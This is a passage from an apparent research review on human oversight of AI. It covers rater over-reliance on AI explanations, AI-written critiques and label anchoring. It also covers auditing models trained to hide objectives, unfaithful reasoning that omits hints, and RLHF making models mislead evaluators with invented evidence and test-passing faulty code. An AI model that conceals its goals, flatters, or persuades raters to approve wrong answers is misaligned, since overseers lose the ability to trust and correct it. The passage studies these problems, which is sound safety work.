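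The main experiment had ten groups of about 72 online workers each. One group worked without the assistant, eight saw different parts of its output, and one saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. All the workers could do their own research online. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was at most 62% confident. Only 60.5% of its verdicts on these were correct, so raters had good reason not to accept them without checking.

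| What raters saw | Right when the assistant was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the full argument missed about 55% of the assistant's errors, while raters working alone missed 38.5%. Those who saw the argument also made about half as many unnecessary corrections, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

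Jain and colleagues conclude that showing raters the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence score leads to over-reliance, while showing only search results and evidence doesn't. The evidence for over-reliance is strong when raters saw the verdict with the reasoning (p < 0.001), and weaker when they saw the verdict with only a confidence score (p = 0.042). Raters who saw the verdict alone, or the reasoning without a verdict, also did worse on the AI's errors than raters without help, but the differences weren't significant. Their accuracy on those errors was roughly 53–57%, based on converting the published estimates to percentages. This suggests that seeing the verdict alone makes people somewhat more likely to accept an error, and that seeing an argument for it increases the effect.

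The evidence that quotations improve ratings is weaker. Their effect on overall accuracy had a p-value of 0.023, but this was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group, and a standard adjustment for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. Overall accuracy also didn't differ significantly between raters who saw only the evidence and raters who saw the full output. The two groups differed greatly only when the assistant was wrong. In those cases, raters who saw only the evidence were right 64% of the time, compared with about 45% for raters who saw the full output.

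The evidence did no harm on those sentences, perhaps because its quotations could still be sound even though it came from runs that had reached the wrong verdict. Suppose a sentence claims that 100 grams of strawberries contain twice the vitamin C an adult needs in a day, and the assistant wrongly calls it accurate. Its quotations give 58.8 mg per 100 grams and a daily need of 40 mg. A rater who sees only these figures has to compare them, and will probably notice that the strawberries contain about one and a half times the daily need. A rater who also reads that several sources confirm the claim may not check the figures.

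Carelessness doesn't seem to fully explain over-reliance. In a further experiment, raters who got at least 80% of their answers right earned a bonus that doubled their hourly pay. Among unassisted raters, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the assistant got wrong. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus. The group that saw two opposing outputs didn't over-rely on the assistant but didn't benefit from it either, with an overall accuracy of 64.9%.

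### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

On the full set of sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. Replacing its verdicts with theirs would therefore make the labels worse. Jain and colleagues instead accepted the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above a threshold, and used the raters' majority vote for the rest. The accuracy of this combination is

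combined accuracy = A + s·(h − a)

where A is the AI's accuracy on everything, s is the share of cases that go to people, and h and a are the accuracy of the people and the AI on that share. With a threshold of 62%, people judged 14.6% of the sentences and got 71.3% of them right by majority vote. The combined accuracy was therefore 87.7% + 0.146 × (71.3% − 60.5%), or 89.3%. That is about 30 more correct labels out of 1,918 (p = 0.012).

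The method works only if the AI's confidence identifies cases where people do better than the AI. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate the gain. The method also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds, but it still needs testing on new data.

Combined accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people were given the assistant's quotations for the doubtful cases. However, the unassisted ratings used for comparison came from an earlier round, and the new round was open to people who had already practised the task. When the researchers later ran both conditions at the same time with practised raters, combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotations. Practice may therefore explain most of the apparent benefit.

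Once raters had practised, seeing the assistant's full output (its reasoning, verdict and confidence) lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). The better people are at a task, the more accuracy they lose by deferring to an assistant that is right only 60% of the time. In Ghai and colleagues' study of income predictions, by contrast, people who knew the task well seemed to benefit from seeing the model's reasons. Those reasons were weights on five familiar features, which are much easier to dispute than a page of argument with citations.

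Two follow-ups, both led by Jain, suggest that the gain from dividing the work doesn't carry over easily to other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading long documents and detecting deception. Dividing the cases by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

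Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied eight sets of tasks that resemble real oversight, such as judging whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is being deceptive. Groups of three unassisted raters, deciding by plurality vote, were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of items the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing the right source would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. None of the methods they tried came close. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, the best method for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate of the two sources.

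Both studies also gave raters help meant to keep them thinking. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two likeliest answers, with an explanation of each, on questions where the AI was unsure. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points, compared with a non-significant 5.3 points on the others.

Shi and colleagues' raters saw up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. This barely changed overall accuracy (61.7%), but on the items that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A second method split each task into parts and had people fill in the parts the model was unsure about. It raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items its own model, Gemini, got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. When shown detailed plans for unsafe actions, unassisted raters recognised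 the danger 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% or 84.9% for assisted raters, depending on the method. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups may have contributed. But the Google DeepMind experiment found the same pattern, and in both studies the overall accuracy figures don't reveal it.

### Critiques that point to possible faults

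A critique lists possible faults in an answer. The idea of training a model to write critiques for raters comes largely from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked people to find as many faults as they could in short summaries of one aspect of a longer text. In half of the reviews, people were also shown up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

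Reviewers found about 50% more flaws when they were given AI critiques. To check that these flaws were real, the researchers had some writers produce summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers also judged which of the reviewers' criticisms were valid, and the share was almost the same with critiques (71%) as without (73%).

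The number of invalid criticisms still rose, because reviewers made more criticisms overall. With help, they made 0.96 valid criticisms per summary instead of 0.62. Combined with the shares above, this implies that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, or roughly one more for every two additional valid ones. The check also covered only summaries that were known to be flawed. When reviewers rated ordinary model-written summaries, critiques raised the share in which they found a fault from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Saunders and colleagues had no independent measure of whether those lower ratings were more accurate.

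McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the method to code that ChatGPT had written. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found them or only sounded expert. The researchers trained a model called CriticGPT on those ratings.

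CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, who took a median of 50 minutes per review. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist and raised more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from its critique and could delete or edit the comments wrote much more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They made these two kinds of error more often than contractors working alone but less often than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The finished reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

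McAleese and colleagues also applied a simpler version of CriticGPT, which wrote one critique instead of searching for the best of several, to answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without critiques gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This comparison favors the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% has no such restriction. Still, it shows that critiques can direct limited human attention to answers that are more likely to be bad.

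### Why a fault is easier to check than a defence

Saunders and colleagues argue for critiques on the grounds that recognising a bug is easier than finding it. An example from McAleese and colleagues illustrates this. A user asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT's comment quotes the line containing this check and warns that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer can test this with a single path, such as "/safedir_old/passwords.txt", which starts with the right characters but lies outside the folder.

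Suppose that the reviewer instead reads a justification explaining that the function works out the file's full path and checks that it begins with the safe folder's name. This is true, but it describes the faulty check without showing why it is faulty. To find the bug, the reviewer would have to think of a path that gets through when it shouldn't. One such counterexample would prove the code faulty, whereas the reviewer could confirm any number of its steps without proving it sound. Recchia and colleagues' participants had a similar problem when they looked up the parts of a translation that were the same in both options.

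Reviewers who believe a mistaken critique also tend to make an unnecessary correction, whereas those who believe a mistaken justification tend to miss a needed one. If they check the critique first, they lose only time. Which error is worse depends on the task, but a developer worried about approval becoming routine will usually prefer too many objections to too few.

These are reasons to expect critiques to work better, but the main experiments didn't test them directly, because neither Saunders and colleagues nor McAleese and colleagues included a group that read justifications of the same answers. The advantage also depends on the fault being in one place. McAleese and colleagues point out that their test programs were short, and that real bugs can be spread over many lines and may be hard to locate or explain.

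A model's critique may also leave out faults that the model can detect. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling good answers from bad than at describing what was wrong, and the gap showed no clear sign of closing in larger models. A rater who relies on critiques would miss any faults that the model detects but doesn't report.

### Faults that a critic misses or invents

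Directing a reviewer's attention to one place can draw it away from others. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 experienced developers review small programs with planted problems. They reviewed some programs without help and others starting from a review by GPT-4. On average, they kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and focused mostly on the lines it mentioned. Developers without help commented on a much wider range of places.

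GPT-4's review helped the developers find more of the minor problems in the code, but not more of the serious ones. Even in Saunders and colleagues' more encouraging experiment, the largest increase was in minor faults. The developers also saved no time, even when Tufano and colleagues gave them a review that identified every planted problem and told them an AI had written it, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

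If GPT-4 doesn't mention a fault, the effect could therefore be similar to approving the code. Reviewers who look mainly at what the critic flags may leave a serious bug elsewhere in the program uncorrected. This habit will seem more reasonable with a critic that is usually reliable.

False alarms have become less common in recent models. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) re-examined Jin and Chen's finding that models reject many more correct programs when they also have to explain the fault and fix it. The average false rejection rate in the original results was 60.7% under these instructions. Farrag found that part of the original code for checking programs never ran the tests it was supposed to run. With newer models and corrected labels, the rate was 3.7% when the model gave only a verdict and 5.9% when it also explained and fixed the fault.

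Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when most of the work is sound. Suppose 10 out of 100 programs have bugs. At the rates Farrag measured, a model that explains and fixes faults would correctly reject nearly all 10, but it would also reject about 5 of the 90 sound programs. About a third of its objections would be wrong, and each would come with a fluent explanation. Farrag tested only models, so the study doesn't show how many of those objections a human rater would accept. When the model correctly rejected a program, its fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time. If a fix can be run, a rater can use it to check the critique without relying on the explanation.

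### Labels that move towards the model's

Many annotation projects now have a model suggest labels for people to review. On subjective tasks, reviewers can't look up the right answer, and several labels may be defensible. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much suggestions change people's labels on such a task. The study's 410 annotators read quotations from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination in New York, and chose which themes applied. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

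Without suggestions, the annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned. With them, they chose 81–87%, depending on how the page displayed the suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The five annotators unanimously agreed with 8% of GPT-4's themes when they hadn't seen them, and with up to 38% when the page had already highlighted them. Anyone who judges quality by agreement between annotators would conclude that the suggestions had improved the labels.

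The suggestions also changed how common one motive appeared to be. Unassisted annotators found 4 quotations out of 200 in which people said they had based a vaccination decision on data. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which made this one of the more common motives. The suggestions didn't save time, although this may be partly because annotators also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the community better.

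Evaluating the model against the reviewed labels makes it look much better than it is. With no change to the model, GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 out of 1 against the unassisted labels to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score for Meta's Llama model, also unchanged, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

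Schroeder and colleagues showed raters the model's labels without reasons, so this shift came from anchoring alone. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that adding an argument could increase the shift, but their task was fact-checking, which has right answers, unlike identifying themes. On a subjective task, moving towards the model's labels isn't necessarily a mistake, since they may reflect something people overlooked. But if the developer wants to learn how people interpret the text, the shift defeats the purpose of asking them.

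Model suggestions can help when annotators tend to overlook things. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) had annotators label what a sentence reveals about its speaker, across more than 10,000 examples. They were usually right when they applied a label but often failed to apply one. A model identified some of these omissions, such as a missing "vegetarian" label on an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" In a set of examples chosen for disagreements, annotators had found only about half of the cases for many labels, which probably overstates how much they missed overall. Annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own first judgment.

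People also let more errors pass when correcting them takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to say whether a figure was wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. This is a problem for corrective feedback in general, because accepting an answer usually takes one click, while correcting it requires working out the right answer.

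A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Beck and colleagues had measured people's attitudes to AI in a separate survey a week earlier, and these attitudes predicted performance better than age, education or other demographic factors. Sceptics caught more of the errors, and people who favoured automation accepted more of them. Raters with different attitudes to AI could therefore produce noticeably different training data from the same suggestions, even on a task where each figure is either right or wrong.

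## Whether a language model describes its own goals truthfully

Merker and colleagues' robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it. Nobody can guarantee that a language model will describe its objective correctly, because the objective comes from training, usually without anyone having written it down, and the same network generates the description.

Suppose an assistant puts chocolate in an omelette recipe. When the user asks why, the assistant says the user seemed to like sweet food, and the user replies that they don't. This correction is useful if the assistant's explanation was true. But the assistant may have added chocolate because it learned in training that raters prefer recipes containing it. In that case, it will learn something about this user's tastes from the correction but will keep adding chocolate to other users' recipes.

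To find out a model's actual goals, a developer can ask it, read the reasoning it writes before answering, or translate its internal activity into text.

### Asking the model

Checking a model's answer about its goals requires a model whose goals are already known. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, each a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Some learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents describing it.

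At that point, the models often described their hidden behaviour readily when asked. The researchers then trained them not to, using an automated system to draw out admissions, having another model remove anything revealing from those replies, and training on the results. The models then admitted to the behaviour far less often, but they still showed it more strongly than the original Llama did. The behaviour might not survive all training of this kind, since the researchers had mixed in examples of it to preserve it. But a model's description of itself can evidently change while its conduct stays much the same.

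An AI investigator then tried to identify each hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of up to ten guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs by chatting with the models, often because the behaviour showed up in ordinary replies. The most successful method reached 58.0% by having the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, outside the chat format in which it had learned not to disclose the behaviour.

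### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this reasoning as faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through the written reasoning. The reasoning should therefore include everything in the prompt that affected the answer. Changing the reasoning should also change the answer. If it doesn't, the reasoning may be a justification for a conclusion the model had already reached.

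Researchers usually test this with hints. Suppose a model answers B to an exam question, but switches to C when the prompt mentions that a professor favours C. Faithful reasoning would mention the professor. Researchers at Anthropic ran such tests on reasoning models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the rate for reasoning models below 20%, so the figure probably depends on which models and hints are counted. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models denied seeing any hint while demonstrably using one.

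Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights and found that their reasoning acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time, but the answers shown to the user did so only about 28.6% of the time. A follow-up, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examined 10,506 cases in which a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, with rates ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A person who corrects a model after reading only its answer will often lack information that was in its reasoning.

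These figures are rough. Young identified acknowledgements by searching for keywords, which can count responses that mention a hint but don't attribute the answer to it. Some of the 10,506 wrong answers may also have had nothing to do with the hint. On a question with four options, a model that picks a wrong answer at random will pick the hinted one a third of the time, and there is then no influence to acknowledge.

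Hints are also an easier test than objectives, because the model can quote a hint from the prompt, whereas an objective learned in training may not appear there. Lindsey, of Anthropic, explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide, since newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

### Translating internal activity into text

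When a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have often broken these into components and then worked out what each one represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys methods that describe the activations in ordinary language instead.

The hard part is knowing whether the description is right. One approach is to train the describing model on cases where another procedure has already supplied an explanation, as *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) does. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that doesn't need such explanations. They make two copies of the model. One turns an activation h into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that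 text alone, giving ĥ. Training makes the difference between h and ĥ as small as possible. The score is

share of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the texts are no more use than always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The Anthropic team's systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20–40% of the variation was lost in translation.

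Text can score well without being true or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude, but the writing still got worse as training went on.

One experiment tested whether text translations of a model's activations capture what drives its choices. The user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the translations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translations, turned the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model became much more likely to give an odd number. In a similar test on a poem, replacing a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse" worked about half the time.

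Translated activations have also helped researchers trace a fault to the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The translations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A rater who rejected the Russian replies one by one would have left those examples in the data.

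But the translations also contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one translation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that further training doesn't reduce the rate of false claims. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were right more often than those that didn't. A reader can check a claim about the passage against the text but has no equivalent check for a claim about the model's motives, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues try to confirm important findings by other methods.

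Lindsey reports that translating a model's activations is proving tractable, but fully explaining its mechanisms has been difficult. Anthropic already builds monitors on such tools but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are also slow, because the system writes hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation it translates. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says this makes the system impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

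### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. This single objective was behind dozens of odd behaviours. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but others were not, such as an aversion to recommending that users see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing that it was doing so.

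Correcting such a model one output at a time would be slow. A reviewer who deletes the chocolate from a recipe has addressed only one of 47 behaviours, and the next reply may show another, such as asking the user for a tip.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes in finding this objective depended heavily on access to the training data. For example, AI auditors using a tool that breaks activations into components succeeded only when the tool had been trained on the invented documents, so it may have served partly as a way to search them.

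The team repeated the audit with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, which they chose because it had no information about the original study. The auditor could always talk to the model, but what else it could inspect varied.

| What the auditor could inspect | Did it find the objective? |
|---|---|
| No training data or translated activations | In less than 3% of runs, even with other tools for reading activations |
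| Translated activations but no training data | In 12–15% of runs |
| Data from the first stage only | Searching worked well, and translations added nothing |
| Data from both stages | Less often than with the first stage only, but translations helped |

The auditor did worse with more data because it assumed the fault came from the second stage and mostly searched there. When it had only the first stage's data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once.

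In a typical success without training data, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, translated the activations across the reply, and found descriptions such as "known reward model biases". The result depended on which layer the researchers translated. Translations from a later layer often mentioned individual preferences but not what connected them.

A success rate of 12–15% is a clear improvement on 3%, but the auditor still failed most of the time. The grading may also have favoured the new method. An AI judge graded the reports using rules that the team had extended to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they had found the old rules too strict on it. Two team members graded 22 reports by hand to check the new rules.

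*AuditBench* reports weaker results for tools that look inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator five such tools, including another method of translating activations. The tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder form of secrecy training. They made almost no difference when the models had learned from example conversations. Sometimes a tool revealed the right evidence but the investigator failed to use it. Marks and colleagues' model had learned about its objective from documents, which may have made it easier to audit.

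The Anthropic audit ended when the auditor submitted its report, so it didn't test whether knowing the objective improves corrections. One result suggests the benefit could be limited. Translations helped the auditor connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours it found. A rater who knows that a model is trying to get high scores from a reward model still has to recognise each instance. They will probably notice when the model asks for a tip, but might easily miss that a reply about chest pain doesn't mention a doctor.

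The audit also did not test whether corrections would remove the objective. Raters could penalise all 47 behaviours, and the model could keep the same objective while learning more accurately what raters dislike. A developer who knows the objective can also look for the data that produced it, as Anthropic did with the Russian replies. An experiment on correction would need to retrain the model both ways and check whether it still acted on preferences that nobody had corrected.

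### When ratings reward convincing explanations

Training a model on people's ratings also shapes its later explanations. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer and could defend it in several ways. Raters reject the defences in which they notice a flaw and approve the others, so training makes the model write more like the approved ones. The next raters notice fewer flaws and approve more wrong answers, and their approvals train the next reward model.

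Training can raise approval without making answers any better. If a is the share of answers that are right, and people approve a share r of the right answers and w of the wrong ones, then

approval = a·r + (1 − a)·w

Suppose a model is right half the time, and people approve 70% of its right answers and 41% of its wrong ones. Overall approval is 55.5%. If the model's arguments become persuasive enough for people to approve 65% of its wrong answers, overall approval rises to 67.5%. To get the same increase through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 91% of the time. On hard questions, it may be much easier for training to make the model more persuasive than to make it that accurate.

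In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of this with human evaluators. They trained small language models in the usual way and had people judge outputs from before and after training. In one task, the model answered a question about a long text and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. The first task had 35 evaluators and the second had 10, and they didn't know which version of the model had produced each output.

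The researchers used two rewards for the questions. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other was based on people's general preferences when comparing chatbots. The false-approval rates below cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Change in approval of all outputs |
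|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct. In the first row, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

The model's outputs changed, but the evaluators' effort did not fall. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which was easy to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, evaluators were very confident in a wrong answer because the model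 had made up statistics to support it.

The programs became harder to read and better at passing the tests that evaluators wrote. One faulty program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed more of the full set, 58.3%, but failed the evaluator's first test, so the evaluator correctly rejected it as faulty.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore seems to come from the gap between what people approve of and what is correct, rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

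The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters each, and the evaluators had little time. For the programs, the researchers replaced human ratings with a reward for passing two simple tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' judgments almost as well as those judgments did with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63). The study covered only one round of training, and the researchers didn't train a new reward model on the mistaken approvals, so the worsening over several rounds is only a prediction.

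They did find a reason to be cautious about experiments with planted faults. A detector that reads activations had recognised faulty programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their own models, whose misleading outputs had emerged from ordinary training. Tools that find the objective in Marks and colleagues' model may likewise do worse on objectives that nobody planted.

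Wen and colleagues studied models' arguments for their answers, but later work suggests that training can also shape what models say about their goals. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to admit to their hidden behaviour, penalising admissions worked better than only showing the models discreet replies to imitate. Ordinary ratings could have a similar effect by accident. If a model says it praised an essay because people like praise, a rater may mark the reply down for being rude or strange. The model then learns to give a nicer reason, but that rating doesn't discourage the flattery. Young found that training method and model family predicted faithfulness better than model size did. This fits with training affecting how much a model discloses, though it doesn't show that raters are responsible.

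Rewarding correctness would help less with stated goals, because nobody knows the right answers outside experiments with planted objectives. Critiques can help raters notice flaws in an argument, but a critic doesn't know the model's motives either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method avoids rewarding approval by scoring a translation of an activation on how well another copy of the model can rebuild the activation from it. However, this score seems to penalize invented details only slightly if they fit the theme. Deleting false claims from the translations hurt reconstruction less than deleting true ones, but false claims related to the passage still contributed more than irrelevant ones.

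## What to show a reviewer, and when

Developers must decide what to show reviewers even when they can't verify a model's explanation of its objectives. An explanation that makes reviewers more inclined to agree with the model will usually lead them to make fewer unnecessary corrections but miss more necessary ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right.

### Better labels with fewer errors caught

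Suppose reviewers check labels that have only two possible values. The model is right on a share a of the items, and reviewers wrongly change a share u of those. The model is wrong on the other 1 − a, and reviewers catch and correct a share c of its errors. The accuracy of the reviewed labels is therefore

A = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

In an invented example, adding an explanation lowers u from 0.10 to 0.04 and c from 0.60 to 0.40.

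| Model accuracy | Label accuracy, no explanation | Label accuracy, explanation | Errors caught per 1,000 labels, no explanation | Errors caught per 1,000 labels, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78.0% | 73.6% | 240 | 160 |
| 90% | 87.0% | 90.4% | 60 | 40 |

The explanation changes label accuracy by 0.06a − 0.20(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy. It makes the labels better when a is above about 0.77 and worse when a is below that, but in both cases people catch a third fewer errors.

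With the 90% model, the explanation makes the final labels more accurate, but reviewers catch fewer of the model's errors, and catching errors is the only way they improve on its answers. Without the explanation, reviewers change 150 of 1,000 labels, of which 60 were wrong and 90 were right. With it, they change 76, of which 40 were wrong and 36 were right. If an expert then rechecked every changed label and always decided correctly, accuracy would rise to 96% without the explanation and 94% with it. The expert can undo unnecessary corrections but can't find the errors that reviewers missed, because those look the same as labels that reviewers rightly approved. Without the explanation, though, the expert has about twice as many labels to recheck.

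Missed corrections may also do more harm in training than unnecessary ones. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work finding that people's errors tend to be more systematic and less random when they review suggested labels than when they label from scratch. With enough data, a model can often average out random errors, but it will learn systematic ones. If a missed correction does k times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the total harm per 1,000 labels from the 90% model is 90 + 40k without the explanation and 36 + 60k with it. The explanation does more harm than good if k is above 2.7.

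### Raters who make the same mistake

Developers often collect several ratings of each item and take the majority. If three raters each miss 20% of errors independently, the majority misses an error only when at least two of them do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

With five raters, the figure falls to 5.8%. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains that majority voting works only if each rater does better than chance and the raters' errors aren't highly correlated.

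Showing every rater the same explanation can break the second condition. Suppose 15% of the model's errors come with an explanation that fools every rater, and raters miss a few of the other errors independently, so that each still misses 20% in total. The majority of three then misses 15.8%, and adding more raters can't bring this below 15%. If the raters are always misled together, the majority misses the full 20%. Testing raters one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each rater's miss rate is unchanged.

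Measuring agreement between raters wouldn't reveal it either, since shared suggestions also made Schroeder and colleagues' annotators agree more. This can happen even if the raters never talk to each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a similar risk in forecasting, where many people privately consult the same authoritative AI system.

Shared assistance doesn't always make raters' errors more correlated, because an explanation does so only to the extent that it misleads them. In an experiment on cancer diagnosis, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found that people's errors overlapped considerably even without AI. Individuals were right 67.8% of the time and simulated committees 70.5%, but committees would have reached 75.6% if their members' errors had been independent. When people had AI help during the task, their accuracy rose, their remaining errors became more varied, and voting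 helped more. One possible reason is that the AI was right about many of the cases that most people get wrong.

A developer could reduce the overlap by giving raters different kinds of help and leaving at least one without any. Critiques from different models may be useful here. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms or test human raters. The worst system caught only 30 errors, so a rater with a weaker critic would start at a disadvantage.

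### Tasks where people add something

Human review improves on the model's own labels only when people catch more errors than they introduce, that is, when (1 − a)c > au. In the example with the 90% model, reviewers without the explanation fail this test and those with it barely pass.

People working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the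 AI was better (g = −0.54).

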